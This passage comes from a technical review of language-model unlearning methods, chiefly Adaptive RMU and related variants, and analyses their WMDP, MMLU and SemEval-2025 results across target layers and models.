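| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

LLMU trains the model to give unwanted text a lower probability, and SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. Dang and colleagues took the scores for LLMU, SSD and SCRUB from Li and colleagues.

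Adaptive RMU scores 5.1 points lower than RMU on WMDP biology and 2.3 points lower on WMDP cybersecurity. It also scores 1.8 points lower on MMLU, so the loss of general knowledge grows from 1.3 points to 3.1. Dang and colleagues call the result a new state of the art, which is true for the two WMDP scores but not for MMLU.

Adaptive RMU scores 5.1 points lower than RMU on biology, but the extra forgetting is smaller than that because RMU was only 3.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Adaptive RMU's score of 23.7 is within the range expected from guessing. So is its cybersecurity score of 26.5, since 95% of models that guess on all 1,987 questions would score between about 23.1% and 26.9%. Adaptive RMU therefore removes the little knowledge that RMU left on the biology test, and there was little more to gain at this layer.

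A longer target could explain the whole difference. With β = 5, the target is longer than 6.5 unless the original activation norm at layer 7 is below 1.3, and a larger c at this layer also lowers both WMDP and MMLU accuracy. Adaptive RMU may therefore just be at a different point on the same trade-off between WMDP and MMLU accuracy. In their later paper, Dang and colleagues used β = 3 at the same layer, and the average WMDP scores were almost the same, at 28.6 for Adaptive RMU and 28.7 for RMU.

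### Averages over all layers of Zephyr-7B

The gains are larger when averaged over layers. At layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU averages 13.1 points lower than RMU on biology and 3.6 points lower on cybersecurity. At layers 11 to 31, it averages 15.6 points lower on biology and 9.6 points lower on cybersecurity.

Dang and colleagues report overall gains of 14.3 points for biology and 6.6 for cybersecurity. These figures slightly understate the result because they give the two bands of layers equal weight, although the first has 8 layers and the second has 21. Weighting each band by its number of layers gives gains of about 14.9 and 7.9 points.

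These averages mostly measure how poorly c = 6.5 suits layers other than layer 7. Layer 7 contributes only 5.1 points to the early band's biology average, so the other seven layers average about 14. Li and colleagues chose 6.5 only for layer 7 of this model, and anyone tuning RMU for a deep layer would have tried other values.

Adaptive RMU can also improve greatly on RMU and still leave much of the knowledge in place. At layer 11, RMU leaves the biology score at 62.7, almost the same as the original model's. If RMU does equally little at the deeper layers, a gain of 15.6 points puts Adaptive RMU's average there at about 47 or 48. The model would then keep more than half of the original's lead over guessing. Dang and colleagues give no matching average for MMLU, so only their graph shows how much MMLU accuracy is lost across layers.

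### Three more models

The appendix has scores for Adaptive RMU on Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, again with β = 5 and α = 1200. Each cell below lists accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cyber and MMLU, in that order.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 40.7 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 32.5 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 42.1 / 54.5 |
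| 4 | 49.9 / 40.5 / 57.7 | 45.3 / 25.5 / 60.2 | 28.9 / 41.9 / 57.2 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 37.7 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 24.5 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 24.8 / 54.9 |
| 6 | 27.8 / 28.1 / 51.4 | 27.8 / 27.6 / 60.7 | 27.5 / 26.8 / 55.8 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 39.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 27.3 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 26.6 / 47.3 |
| 9 | 26.2 / 25.6 / 56.8 | 36.0 / 26.3 / 59.6 | 25.7 / 26.4 / 53.0 |
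| 10 | 27.1 / 23.9 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 32.5 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 26.7 / 47.4 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 26.1 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 32.3 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 25.7 / 35.1 |
| 12 | 27.1 / 23.6 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 34.1 / 61.5 | 31.4 / 26.5 / 54.5 |
| 13 | 26.0 / 24.3 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 35.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 25.8 / 55.9 |
| 14 | 25.4 / 24.2 / 55.6 | 59.6 / 29.9 / 61.8 | 35.6 / 31.6 / 51.5 |
| 15 | 27.2 / 24.0 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 28.3 / 60.9 | 25.4 / 26.7 / 44.9 |
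| 16 | 34.8 / 25.5 / 53.3 | 41.4 / 27.8 / 61.1 | 35.0 / 27.9 / 57.3 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
| 18 | 32.2 / 24.4 / 52.1 | 35.2 / 33.5 / 61.3 | 56.4 / 38.9 / 56.8 |
| 19 | 27.1 / 24.3 / 56.7 | 41.1 / 28.6 / 61.3 | 38.4 / 26.5 / 56.2 |
| 20 | 31.9 / 24.5 / 58.2 | 60.8 / 39.0 / 61.9 | 45.7 / 26.7 / 57.6 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 26.7 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 28.6 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 26.6 / 58.1 |
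| 22 | 53.4 / 29.8 / 59.4 | 59.3 / 31.7 / 61.7 | 52.0 / 27.4 / 58.3 |
| 23 | 50.4 / 33.9 / 59.6 | 54.6 / 35.5 / 61.2 | 52.4 / 27.7 / 58.1 |
| 24 | 53.2 / 36.2 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 36.9 / 61.5 | 61.1 / 38.9 / 58.2 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 34.3 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 45.5 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 43.9 / 58.6 |
| 26 | 46.0 / 34.6 / 59.7 | 62.2 / 44.8 / 61.7 | 62.2 / 43.4 / 58.7 |
| 27 | 39.0 / 31.4 / 59.4 | 70.0 / 44.4 / 62.0 | 63.2 / 43.7 / 58.6 |
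| 28 | 42.5 / 30.4 / 59.4 | 69.9 / 43.5 / 61.9 | 66.3 / 43.8 / 58.7 |
| 29 | 41.6 / 39.6 / 59.5 | 69.9 / 44.4 / 61.5 | 61.9 / 44.0 / 58.4 |
| 30 | 40.5 / 40.8 / 59.7 | 67.0 / 43.6 / 61.5 | 61.0 / 42.5 / 58.3 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 |

Early target layers work best in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but the clear trend that Dang and colleagues see in these scores does not extend to Yi-6B. The biology scores of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B average 39.0 and 26.8 at layers 3 to 10, 51.1 and 36.1 at layers 11 to 20, and 62.1 and 58.7 at later layers. In Yi-6B, targeting the middle layers produces the most forgetting. Its biology score averages 40.1 at layers 3 to 10, 28.9 at layers 11 to 20 and 46.5 at layers 21 to 31.

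In Yi-6B, targeting the middle layers also does the most damage, lowering MMLU from 60.0 to an average of 52.3. Mistral-7B loses even more at some layers. Its MMLU score falls from 58.7 to 35.1 when the target is layer 11. The model has then lost much of its ability to answer four-option questions on any subject, so its biology score of 27.6 is poor evidence of selective forgetting.

Llama-3-8B loses at most 2.4 points on MMLU whichever layer is used for unlearning, but it keeps most of its biology knowledge at more than half of the layers. The same β and α are therefore too strong for some layers of Yi-6B and Mistral-7B and too weak for many layers of Llama-3-8B. Scaling by the activation norm was meant to remove such differences, so the norm can't be their only cause.

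Adaptive RMU has almost no effect near the end of the network. When it is applied at layer 31, all three models score within 1.3 points of their original biology accuracy, and their MMLU scores also barely change. Plotting the activation norm during these runs would help show whether training ended before the activations reached their large-norm targets.

The two hazardous subjects often respond differently. With the target at layer 3 or 4, Mistral-7B loses nearly all its biology knowledge but almost none of its cybersecurity knowledge. At layers 21 to 23, cybersecurity accuracy instead falls to about 27% while biology accuracy stays between 42% and 52%, and MMLU drops by less than one point. Yi-6B also keeps its cybersecurity knowledge at layers 3 and 4, as Zephyr-7B does under ordinary RMU, and a longer target vector doesn't remove it.

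### Does it work at most layers?

Dang and colleagues claim that Adaptive RMU makes unlearning "effective with most layers". They don't define "effective", so the answer depends on the threshold.

Under a lenient threshold, a run passes if its biology score is 40% or less, which means the model has lost roughly two thirds of its original lead over random guessing. Yi-6B passes at 17 of the 29 layers and Mistral-7B at 16, but Llama-3-8B passes at only 8. By this standard, the claim holds for two of the three models. Across all three, 41 of the 87 runs pass, slightly less than half.

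This threshold doesn't account for general knowledge, so a method that destroyed the whole model would pass at every layer. The next table adds a limit on MMLU loss and also includes a stricter biology threshold of 35%, at which the model has lost at least about three quarters of its lead.

| Biology accuracy | MMLU loss | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | All 87 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
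| 40% or less | no limit | 17 | 8 | 16 | 41 |
| 40% or less | 5 points or less | 9 | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| 40% or less | 3 points or less | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| 35% or less | 5 points or less | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| 35% or less | 3 points or less | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Under any of these limits on the MMLU loss, no model passes at more than 10 of its 29 layers. Under the strictest limit, the passing layers are 13 and 20 in Yi-6B, 5 to 8 and 21 in Llama-3-8B, and 4, 6, 7, 16 and 17 in Mistral-7B. Layer 4 of Mistral-7B is a doubtful inclusion because its cybersecurity score is still 41.9.

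Small changes in score could alter the exact counts. Three of the twelve runs are right at a limit, and three others miss the biology threshold by half a point or less (layer 5 of Yi-6B and layers 17 and 18 of Llama-3-8B). With 1,273 questions, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The headline run on Zephyr-7B would fail the strictest test because it lost 3.1 points on MMLU. However these borderline cases are counted, Adaptive RMU works well at a minority of layers, which vary by model.

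Adaptive RMU succeeds at some deep layers, which is an advance on RMU with c = 6.5. At layer 21 of Llama-3-8B, the WMDP biology score falls from 71.2 to 33.7, while MMLU drops by 1.2 points. But its best runs are no better than RMU's at its best layer, so the wider choice of layers is of little benefit to someone who needs only one. At layer 6 of Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU brings the two WMDP scores to 27.8 and 27.6 and loses 1.3 points on MMLU. RMU on Zephyr-7B reached 28.8 on both and also lost 1.3 points.

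### Jumps between neighbouring layers

The scores don't change smoothly with depth. In Yi-6B, the biology score is 26.1 with the target at layer 7, 63.3 at layer 8 and 26.2 at layer 9. Mistral-7B goes from 27.4 at layer 17 to 56.4 at layer 18, then down to 38.4 at layer 19. Llama-3-8B has an isolated success at layer 21, where the biology score is 33.7, with scores of 60.8 and 59.3 on either side.

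Adaptive RMU also fails at five consecutive layers of Llama-3-8B, from 10 to 14. The model's biology score jumps from 36.0 at layer 9 to 65.1 at layer 10, stays between 59.6 and 65.2 up to layer 14, and falls to 44.4 at layer 15. Adaptive RMU can therefore fail at a single layer or a block of layers between layers where it works.

The choice of exam questions can't explain jumps of 30 or more points, and depth and activation norm don't explain them in any simple way. Runs with neighbouring target layers share two of their three trained layers. The norms at neighbouring layers are usually similar too, and Adaptive RMU is supposed to correct for any difference.

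Yi-6B seems to have barely changed at layer 8. Its cybersecurity score falls from 41.1 to 39.3, and its MMLU score from 60.0 to 59.9. This looks more like a failure to train than a poor trade-off between forgetting and side effects. The failures at layers 10 to 14 of Llama-3-8B are different, because cybersecurity falls by 9 to 14 points while the model keeps most of its biology knowledge.

The retain penalty may explain such abrupt changes, because it blocks most of the forgetting if even a tenth of the change carries over to ordinary text. A moderate difference in how well two layers separate virology from ordinary text could then determine whether the model forgets at all. The random direction u or the order of the training texts could also matter. If so, the failure at layer 8 of Yi-6B might not recur in another run.

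Repeating the run would settle that question, but Dang and colleagues report one score for each setting and don't show how scores vary across random seeds. Five repeats at each of layers 7, 8 and 9 of Yi-6B would take 15 runs of 500 updates each, about half as much training as they did on that model. Until someone does this, a single failure or success at a layer is weak evidence about the layer itself.

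### What the comparison with RMU lacks

The paper gives no scores for RMU with a fixed coefficient on Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The results therefore show how much these models forget under Adaptive RMU, but not how much of that is due to scaling the target. Adaptive RMU lowers all three models' biology scores at many deep layers, but RMU with a large enough fixed coefficient might do the same.

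The later paper by Dang and colleagues reports RMU scores at layer 7 for two of the models, which fills a small part of this gap. It uses a coefficient of 20 for Llama-3-8B and 6.5 for Mistral-7B. The WMDP column below is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| Model | Method at layer 7 | WMDP | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU, c = 20 | 31.4 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 28.1 | 60.0 |
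| Mistral-7B | RMU, c = 6.5 | 31.7 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

On Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU forgets about three points more than ordinary RMU, with almost no further loss on MMLU. This is the best evidence in its favour at a standard layer. However, the runs come from two papers with slightly different training settings, and the gap is not much larger than the 2.4 points between two published runs of ordinary RMU. On Mistral-7B, Adaptive RMU forgets 5.4 points more but loses another 2.5 points on MMLU, a trade-off similar to the one on Zephyr-7B.

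This similarity is expected because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The two share an architecture and most of what they learned, so the four models amount to about three independent tests. All four have six to eight billion parameters. Dang and colleagues list model size as a limitation, which they attribute to their computing budget.

The tuning was also uneven, because they tried four values of β but did not tune c. They describe no separate set of questions for choosing β, so they may have chosen it using the same WMDP and MMLU scores they report. With only four candidates, any resulting bias is probably small. The fixed c is a bigger concern than this bias, especially for the 15.6-point gain at the deeper layers.

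### Economics, law and physics

WMDP covers specialised knowledge that rarely appears in ordinary exams. Dang and colleagues tested whether Adaptive RMU can also remove more common subjects, using three groups of MMLU questions: high school microeconomics and macroeconomics, international and professional law, and high school and college physics. They used forget sets that Li and colleagues had released for these subjects, kept Wikitext as the retain set, and trained Zephyr-7B with the same β and α as before. They measured what the model retained with questions from the remaining MMLU subjects.

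The table shows a selection of target layers, including all those from 5 to 12.

| Target layer | Economics | Law | Physics | Remaining subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.0 | 55.6 | 38.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 37.9 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 28.8 | 39.3 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| 8 | 28.8 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
| 9 | 27.0 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 36.0 |
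| 10 | 34.6 | 21.5 | 21.0 | 44.8 |
| 11 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 35.2 |
| 12 | 42.1 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 52.9 |
| 18 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 47.8 |
| 19 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| 21 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 30.3 |
| 31 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 38.6 | 59.0 |

The model forgets the three subjects, with all three scores close to guessing at most layers from 5 to 11. But accuracy on the remaining subjects, which it was supposed to keep, falls from 58.9 to between 35 and 45 at the same layers, and to 30.3 at layer 21. On these subjects, the model loses about 40% of its lead over guessing at layer 6, the mildest case, and about 70% at layers 8 and 11. Dang and colleagues call this excessive unlearning.

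No layer successfully unlearns economics or law while preserving the remaining subjects. Wherever the remaining subjects lose three points or less, economics stays at 45.7 or higher and law at 46.0 or higher. Layer 19 does work for physics, lowering its score to 26.9 while the remaining subjects lose only 1.2 points. The original model already scored low on physics, so this was a drop of less than 12 points.

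The average falls by 14 to 24 points at layers 5 to 11, so the damage must be widespread. Some spillover into neighbouring subjects is expected, as with virology in the original RMU experiments, but if three of the roughly fifty remaining subjects fell to chance accuracy and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only about two points.

A likely reason is that these forget sets are harder for the trained layers to separate from other text. Virology papers and hacking code use many words that rarely appear elsewhere, which gives the model a simple signal for when to produce the random vector. Texts on economics, law and physics share much more of their vocabulary and reasoning with other exam subjects. The paper gives only one retained score for each layer, so it can't show which of the three subjects does the most harm. It also has no RMU scores for this test, so the damage may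 come from misdirection in general rather than from scaling the target.

A smaller β or a larger α might reduce the damage, but Dang and colleagues kept both at the values used for WMDP. A retain set closer to the forgotten subject might also help, but when they tried this for biology and cybersecurity, Adaptive RMU failed to remove the targeted knowledge at almost every layer.

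## Choosing the layer to perturb and the layers to train

Dang and colleagues moved the three trained layers whenever they moved the target layer, so either change could explain a good or bad score at a given layer.

### Target layer and trained layers

With the standard settings for Zephyr-7B, the program measures the loss at layer 7 (the target layer) and updates the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7 (the trained layers).

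The trained layers can't come after the target layer, because later layers get no gradient from the loss. With the target at layer 7, for example, the activation depends only on layers 0 to 7, so training only layers 8 to 10 would teach the model nothing. Lowering the target from layer 7 to layer 4 therefore means choosing new trained layers as well.

A higher target layer allows more choices of which layers to train. With the target at layer 20, the trained layers could still be 5 to 7, and the gradient would pass back through the frozen layers in between. In practice the trained layers usually move up too, because the standard recipe trains the target layer and the two before it. In a 32-layer model, that convention allows 30 settings, while choosing the target separately from the three consecutive trained layers would allow 465.

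The trained layers determine where the disruption starts. If training updates layers 18 to 20, a text about viruses passes through layers 0 to 17 exactly as it did in the original model. If training updates layers 5 to 7 with the same target, the activations change from layer 5 onwards. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* sets the perturbed layer and the trained layers separately to control how widely the updates spread through the network.

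A shallow target also saves computing time, because RMU doesn't need to run the layers above it. *Forget What Comes Next* reports that a step of RMU on Zephyr-7B took 9.2 seconds with the target at layer 7, while a step of GradDiff took 15.9 seconds. GradDiff also processes a forget batch and a retain batch, but it computes its loss at the model's output.

### Fourteen sets of layers in OLMo-1B

Dosajh and Sanghi tested layer choice on memorised documents rather than hazardous knowledge. They entered the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Its organisers had fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, to memorise three kinds of document: short stories written by a language model, invented biographies with fake phone and social security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants had to make the models forget roughly half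 of the documents and keep the rest.

The final score is the average of three parts:

- The task score measures forgetting and retention together. It is the harmonic mean of 12 results, which cover completing documents and answering questions about them, for each kind of document and for both halves. A harmonic mean stays low if even one of the results is very poor.
- The membership-inference score measures whether an attacker can tell which texts the model was trained on. The attack relies on a model's loss usually being lower on familiar text.
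- The third part is accuracy on MMLU.

The attack's success is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker learns nothing. The score is 1 − 2·|AUC − 0.5|, so it falls when forgotten texts look either too familiar or too unfamiliar.

The table gives the scores for all 14 sets of layers in OLMo-1B. The target was always the last of the three trained layers.

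| Trained layers | Task score | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 1–3 | 0.542 | 0.081 | 0.249 | 0.291 |
| 2–4 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.250 | 0.336 |
| 3–5 | 0.433 | 0.490 | 0.254 | 0.392 |
| 4–6 | 0.508 | 0.355 | 0.229 | 0.364 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 6–8 | 0.597 | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| 7–9 | 0.616 | 0.332 | 0.245 | 0.398 |
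| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 9–11 | 0.574 | 0.471 | 0.264 | 0.437 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

Layers 12 to 14 had the best final score, 0.554, but their task score of 0.565 was only the seventh best. Layers 5 to 7 had the best task score, 0.637. Layers 12 to 14 had a higher final score than layers 5 to 7 because they scored 0.835 on membership inference, compared with 0.357. That difference added 0.159 to their final score, while their lower task score subtracted only 0.024.

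MMLU barely affected the ranking. Every set of layers scored between 0.229 and 0.265, close to guessing, and so did the model before unlearning. The sweep therefore can't show which layers damage general knowledge least.

The task score of 0.282 for layers 10 to 12 also looks out of place, since the sets on either side scored 0.574 and 0.582. As with the jumps between layers that Dang and colleagues found, a single run can't show whether the layers are unsuitable or the run went badly.

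The organisers then ran the submitted code on documents the entrants had never seen. On OLMo-1B, the membership-inference score held up at 0.793, but the task score fell from 0.565 to 0.412. The final score fell by 0.069 to 0.485, a larger difference than the 0.039 between the best and second-best sets of layers in the sweep.

### The 7B entry

For the 32-layer OLMo-7B, Dosajh and Sanghi used layers 24 to 26 and came fourth. They call these the ideal layers for the model, but they had experimented only on OLMo-1B because they had limited compute. Layer 24 of 32 is at the same relative depth as layer 12 of OLMo-1B's 16, so they probably chose the layers for the larger model by matching depth.

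Their table lists the 7B entry with a task score of 0.387, a membership-inference score of 0.872, an MMLU score of 0.485 and a final score of 0.376. The first three average 0.581, which would have put the entry in second place. The official results from Ramakrishna and colleagues list 0.256 for membership inference, which brings the average to 0.376, matching the table's final score. The 0.872 is consistent with the attack's raw AUC, since 1 − 2·|0.872 − 0.5| is 0.256. The table's baselines use converted scores, so the comparison makes Adaptive RMU look much better on privacy than it was.

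So the late layers' advantage in the small model disappeared in the large one. As AUC is usually interpreted, a value of 0.872 means that the model's outputs still showed signs of its training on the forgotten biographies.

The table below uses the official breakdown to compare what the 7B model forgot with what it kept. It gives the percentage of each document's text that the model still reproduced and the percentage of questions it still answered correctly. Successful unlearning would produce low percentages for documents to forget and high percentages for documents to keep.

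| Documents | Text reproduced: forget | Text reproduced: keep | Questions right: forget | Questions right: keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 40.6 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Invented biographies | 0.6 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Real biographies | 8.4 | 14.5 | 43.4 | 52.6 |

The model answered questions about the two sets of stories equally well. It forgot the personal details of the people it was meant to forget, but it also lost most of the details of the people it was meant to remember. This loss was avoidable with the same data, since the winning team's model forgot nearly all of the unwanted details and still answered 99% of the questions about the other people. General knowledge survived better, with MMLU falling only from 0.494 to 0.485.

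### Are personal facts best removed late?

Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that facts such as phone numbers and addresses are easier to remove from later layers. They contrast such facts with hazardous knowledge, which RMU removes from early layers and which they argue requires deep contextual understanding.

Their evidence for the first half is weak. The late layers did best on membership inference, but the organisers ran that attack only on the real Wikipedia biographies, not on the invented ones, which contain the phone numbers and addresses. In the 7B model, using late layers did remove such details, but for nearly everyone, not just the people to be forgotten.

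The membership-inference score also depends on how strongly the method disrupts the text. A model that has memorised a document starts with an AUC near 1. As unlearning raises the loss on that document, the AUC falls past 0.5 and can end up near 0. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop below 0.5 with a different method, which lowered the AUC of four attacks from about 1.00 to about 0.25. An attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the test and get an AUC of about 0.75.

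Almost any layer might therefore reach a good score at the right steering strength. Dosajh and Sanghi don't report tuning the scaling factor β separately for each set of layers, so the AUC for their late layers may have been close to 0.5 by chance. The score of 0.357 for layers 5 to 7 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.82 or 0.18, and the table doesn't show which. An AUC of 0.82 would mean those layers needed stronger steering, while 0.18 would mean they needed weaker steering.

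*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), from the team that came second on the 7B model, also warns against judging unlearning by membership inference and text overlap alone. The team's task score of 0.944 was the best among the top five teams, but its membership-inference score was only 0.048.

Another entry, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), used causal mediation on the same OLMo models, and its results point towards early layers. The team disturbed the activations, then restored the original ones at selected layers, and found that restoring layers 0 to 5 brought back the correct answer. They then trained the early layers with a form of GradDiff. On OLMo-7B, the entry reached a task score of 0.964 and a membership-inference score of 0.894, both far above the Adaptive RMU entry's.

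But the 7B entry's MMLU score fell to 0.275, and the organisers disqualified it for losing too much general knowledge. Its final score of 0.711 would otherwise have won. The two entries also used different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers. It does show that early layers can remove these personal facts, at least when damage to other knowledge is acceptable.

The claim about hazardous concepts is based on other people's experiments with other models, retain sets and tests. Even those results are mixed, since Adaptive RMU removed the most biology knowledge from Yi-6B at the middle layers. A direct test would use one model that scores well above chance on MMLU before unlearning, try both kinds of forget set on the same sets of layers, and tune β separately for each.

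The theoretical arguments are no stronger. Turani and colleagues argue that networks encode facts about particular people and things in early layers, and that the choice of layer matters more for hazardous knowledge because questions about it require higher-level reasoning. Dosajh and Sanghi argue the reverse. Each explanation fits the layers that its proponents found worked best with their own method.

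### Choosing a location by measuring sensitivity

Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, object that RMU chooses its layer by trial and error, which gives no guidance on where to intervene. They instead look for sensitive attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer.

One way to find the most sensitive attention heads is to freeze the model and multiply each entry of a head's output z by an adjustable factor, so that z becomes (1 + A) ⊙ z. Training adjusts A to improve the model's predictions of forget-set text, with a penalty that keeps most of A's values near zero. The heads with the largest ‖A‖ count as the most sensitive. This procedure doesn't compare forget-set text with ordinary text, so a head could also score highly because it handles the style of scientific papers.

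Unlearning then alternates between two updates. The first changes the model's weights to reduce the ordinary RMU loss at one layer. The second keeps the weights fixed and adjusts small vectors added to the selected heads to bring the model's predictions on forget-set text back towards the original model's. The weight updates therefore train the model to forget even when these vectors counteract the forgetting.

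The rule determines where to apply this disturbance but not which layer to target, so it doesn't address the original complaint. On Zephyr-7B, the most sensitive heads were mainly in layers 5 to 9. That range includes layer 7, RMU's usual target, which gives some support to the choice that Tian and Zhou criticise.

They also compared the selected heads with fixed locations. The next table shows their results converted to WMDP biology accuracy, which was 64.6% in the original model. They fine-tuned on texts from the forget set to see how quickly the knowledge came back.

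| Location of the disturbance | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on 25 texts | After fine-tuning on 50 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected heads | 29.9 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Early layers | 34.9 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Middle layers | 31.8 | 50.2 | 60.8 |
| Late layers | 30.6 | 58.5 | 63.6 |
| All layers | 35.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 |

The selected heads did best in all three columns, but ordinary RMU reached 29.1% after unlearning, so the selection didn't increase forgetting. The selection mattered more after fine-tuning, but the simpler choice of disturbing every head in the layer that RMU uses did slightly better there, with 45.2% after 25 texts and 56.9% after 50, although its accuracy before fine-tuning was higher, at 36.1%. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU scores, so it is unknown how much disturbing each location reduces general knowledge.

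### Choosing a location by depth

GUARD-IT, the method of Turani and colleagues, trains no layers, so the only choice is which layer to perturb. It first groups the forget-set texts by topic and stores the average activation for each group. When a user's question resembles one of the groups, the method intervenes at one layer, rotating the activation away from the stored direction without changing its norm. Other questions go through the original model. The forgotten content stays in the weights, so the method suits only models that users can't download.

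They chose the layer by running a sweep on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. At each layer they tried ten rotation strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. One score combined forgetting with retained ability, and another measured the fluency of answers to forget-set questions.

At strength 0.1, layers 1 to 4 had combined scores of 0.52 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for layers 9 to 14. By strength 0.2, layers 1 and 2 produced broken text, with fluency below 0.7. Among layers with fluency of at least 0.80 at that strength, layers 4 and 7 had the best combined scores, at 0.65 and 0.66. Turani and colleagues chose layer 4, which is a quarter of the way through the network.

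They then used the same fraction for other models: layer 7 of 28 and layer 8 of 32 in larger Llama models, layers 9 of 35 and 11 of 42 in two Gemma models, and layer 6 of 24 in Qwen. They write that the best layer falls in the first quarter across all model families, but they say they applied the fraction to Gemma and Qwen as a rule instead of repeating the sweep. The good results on those two families show that the rule is usable, but not that another layer would have been worse.

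A wider search on the larger Llama models found some better layers outside the first quarter, including layer 12 of 28 and layers 9 and 11 of 32. On the 8B model, the search raised the combined score from 0.58 to 0.64 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, but only from 0.58 to 0.59 for 5%. Some of that gain may come from other settings, because the search also tuned the strength, the threshold for recognising a forgotten topic and the way of averaging activations.

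For hazardous knowledge, the layer was recalibrated on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 43.1 to 26.5 on WMDP cyber and from 58.9 to 58.1 on MMLU, compared with published RMU scores of 28.2 and 57.5. The gain over RMU on WMDP is small, and RMU's score was already close to random guessing.

The TOFU comparison was less even because RMU targeted layer 7 with a steering coefficient of 2 in every Llama model. In the 8B model, RMU raised the forgetting score only from 0.01 to 0.02. The small coefficient is a more likely cause than the layer's depth. Dang and colleagues needed a coefficient of 20 at the same layer of the closely related Llama-3-8B, and layer 7 of 32 is close to a quarter of the way through the model.

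### How much a better layer can help

*Forget What Comes Next* tests several layers without a rule for selecting one. On TOFU, it runs RMU on Llama-3.2-1B at the usual layer 7 and at layers 6, 11 and 15, with several coefficients and learning rates, then plots the best trade-offs between forgetting and retained ability across all runs. This avoids relying on a single combined score, which decided the ranking in the SemEval sweep. But the paper doesn't report scores by layer, so readers can't tell which layer produced each result.

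The trained layers changed along with the target here too. For targets 6, 11 and 15, training updated layers 4 to 6, 9 to 11 and 13 to 15, respectively. For target 7, the program could update all the model's weights, but in practice this meant layers 0 to 7, because the gradient doesn't reach layers above the target. So even separate scores would have mixed the effect of the target's position with the effect of training eight layers instead of three.

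Another experiment in the paper shows that choosing a better layer can't make RMU work when the forget and retain sets are too similar. The model first learned the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people. It then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their majors. Questions about a person's occupation and major contain the same name and differ in only a few words.

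With its layers and other settings tuned, RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options, but accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19%. The paper's method, PINT, made the model forget the occupations about as well and kept accuracy on majors at 97%. PINT removes from the last layer only the information that helps predict the forgotten words, so it doesn't need to push all forget-set activations towards one vector.

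## Combining misdirection with other targets and losses

Some variants keep RMU's two-part loss but change the target or which parts of the activation the loss counts. Others modify the training while using the same target, usually so that later fine-tuning restores less of the unlearned knowledge. Researchers have also tested several of these changes on losses without a random vector, which shows how much of a gain depends on misdirection.

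### Adding to the activation instead of replacing it

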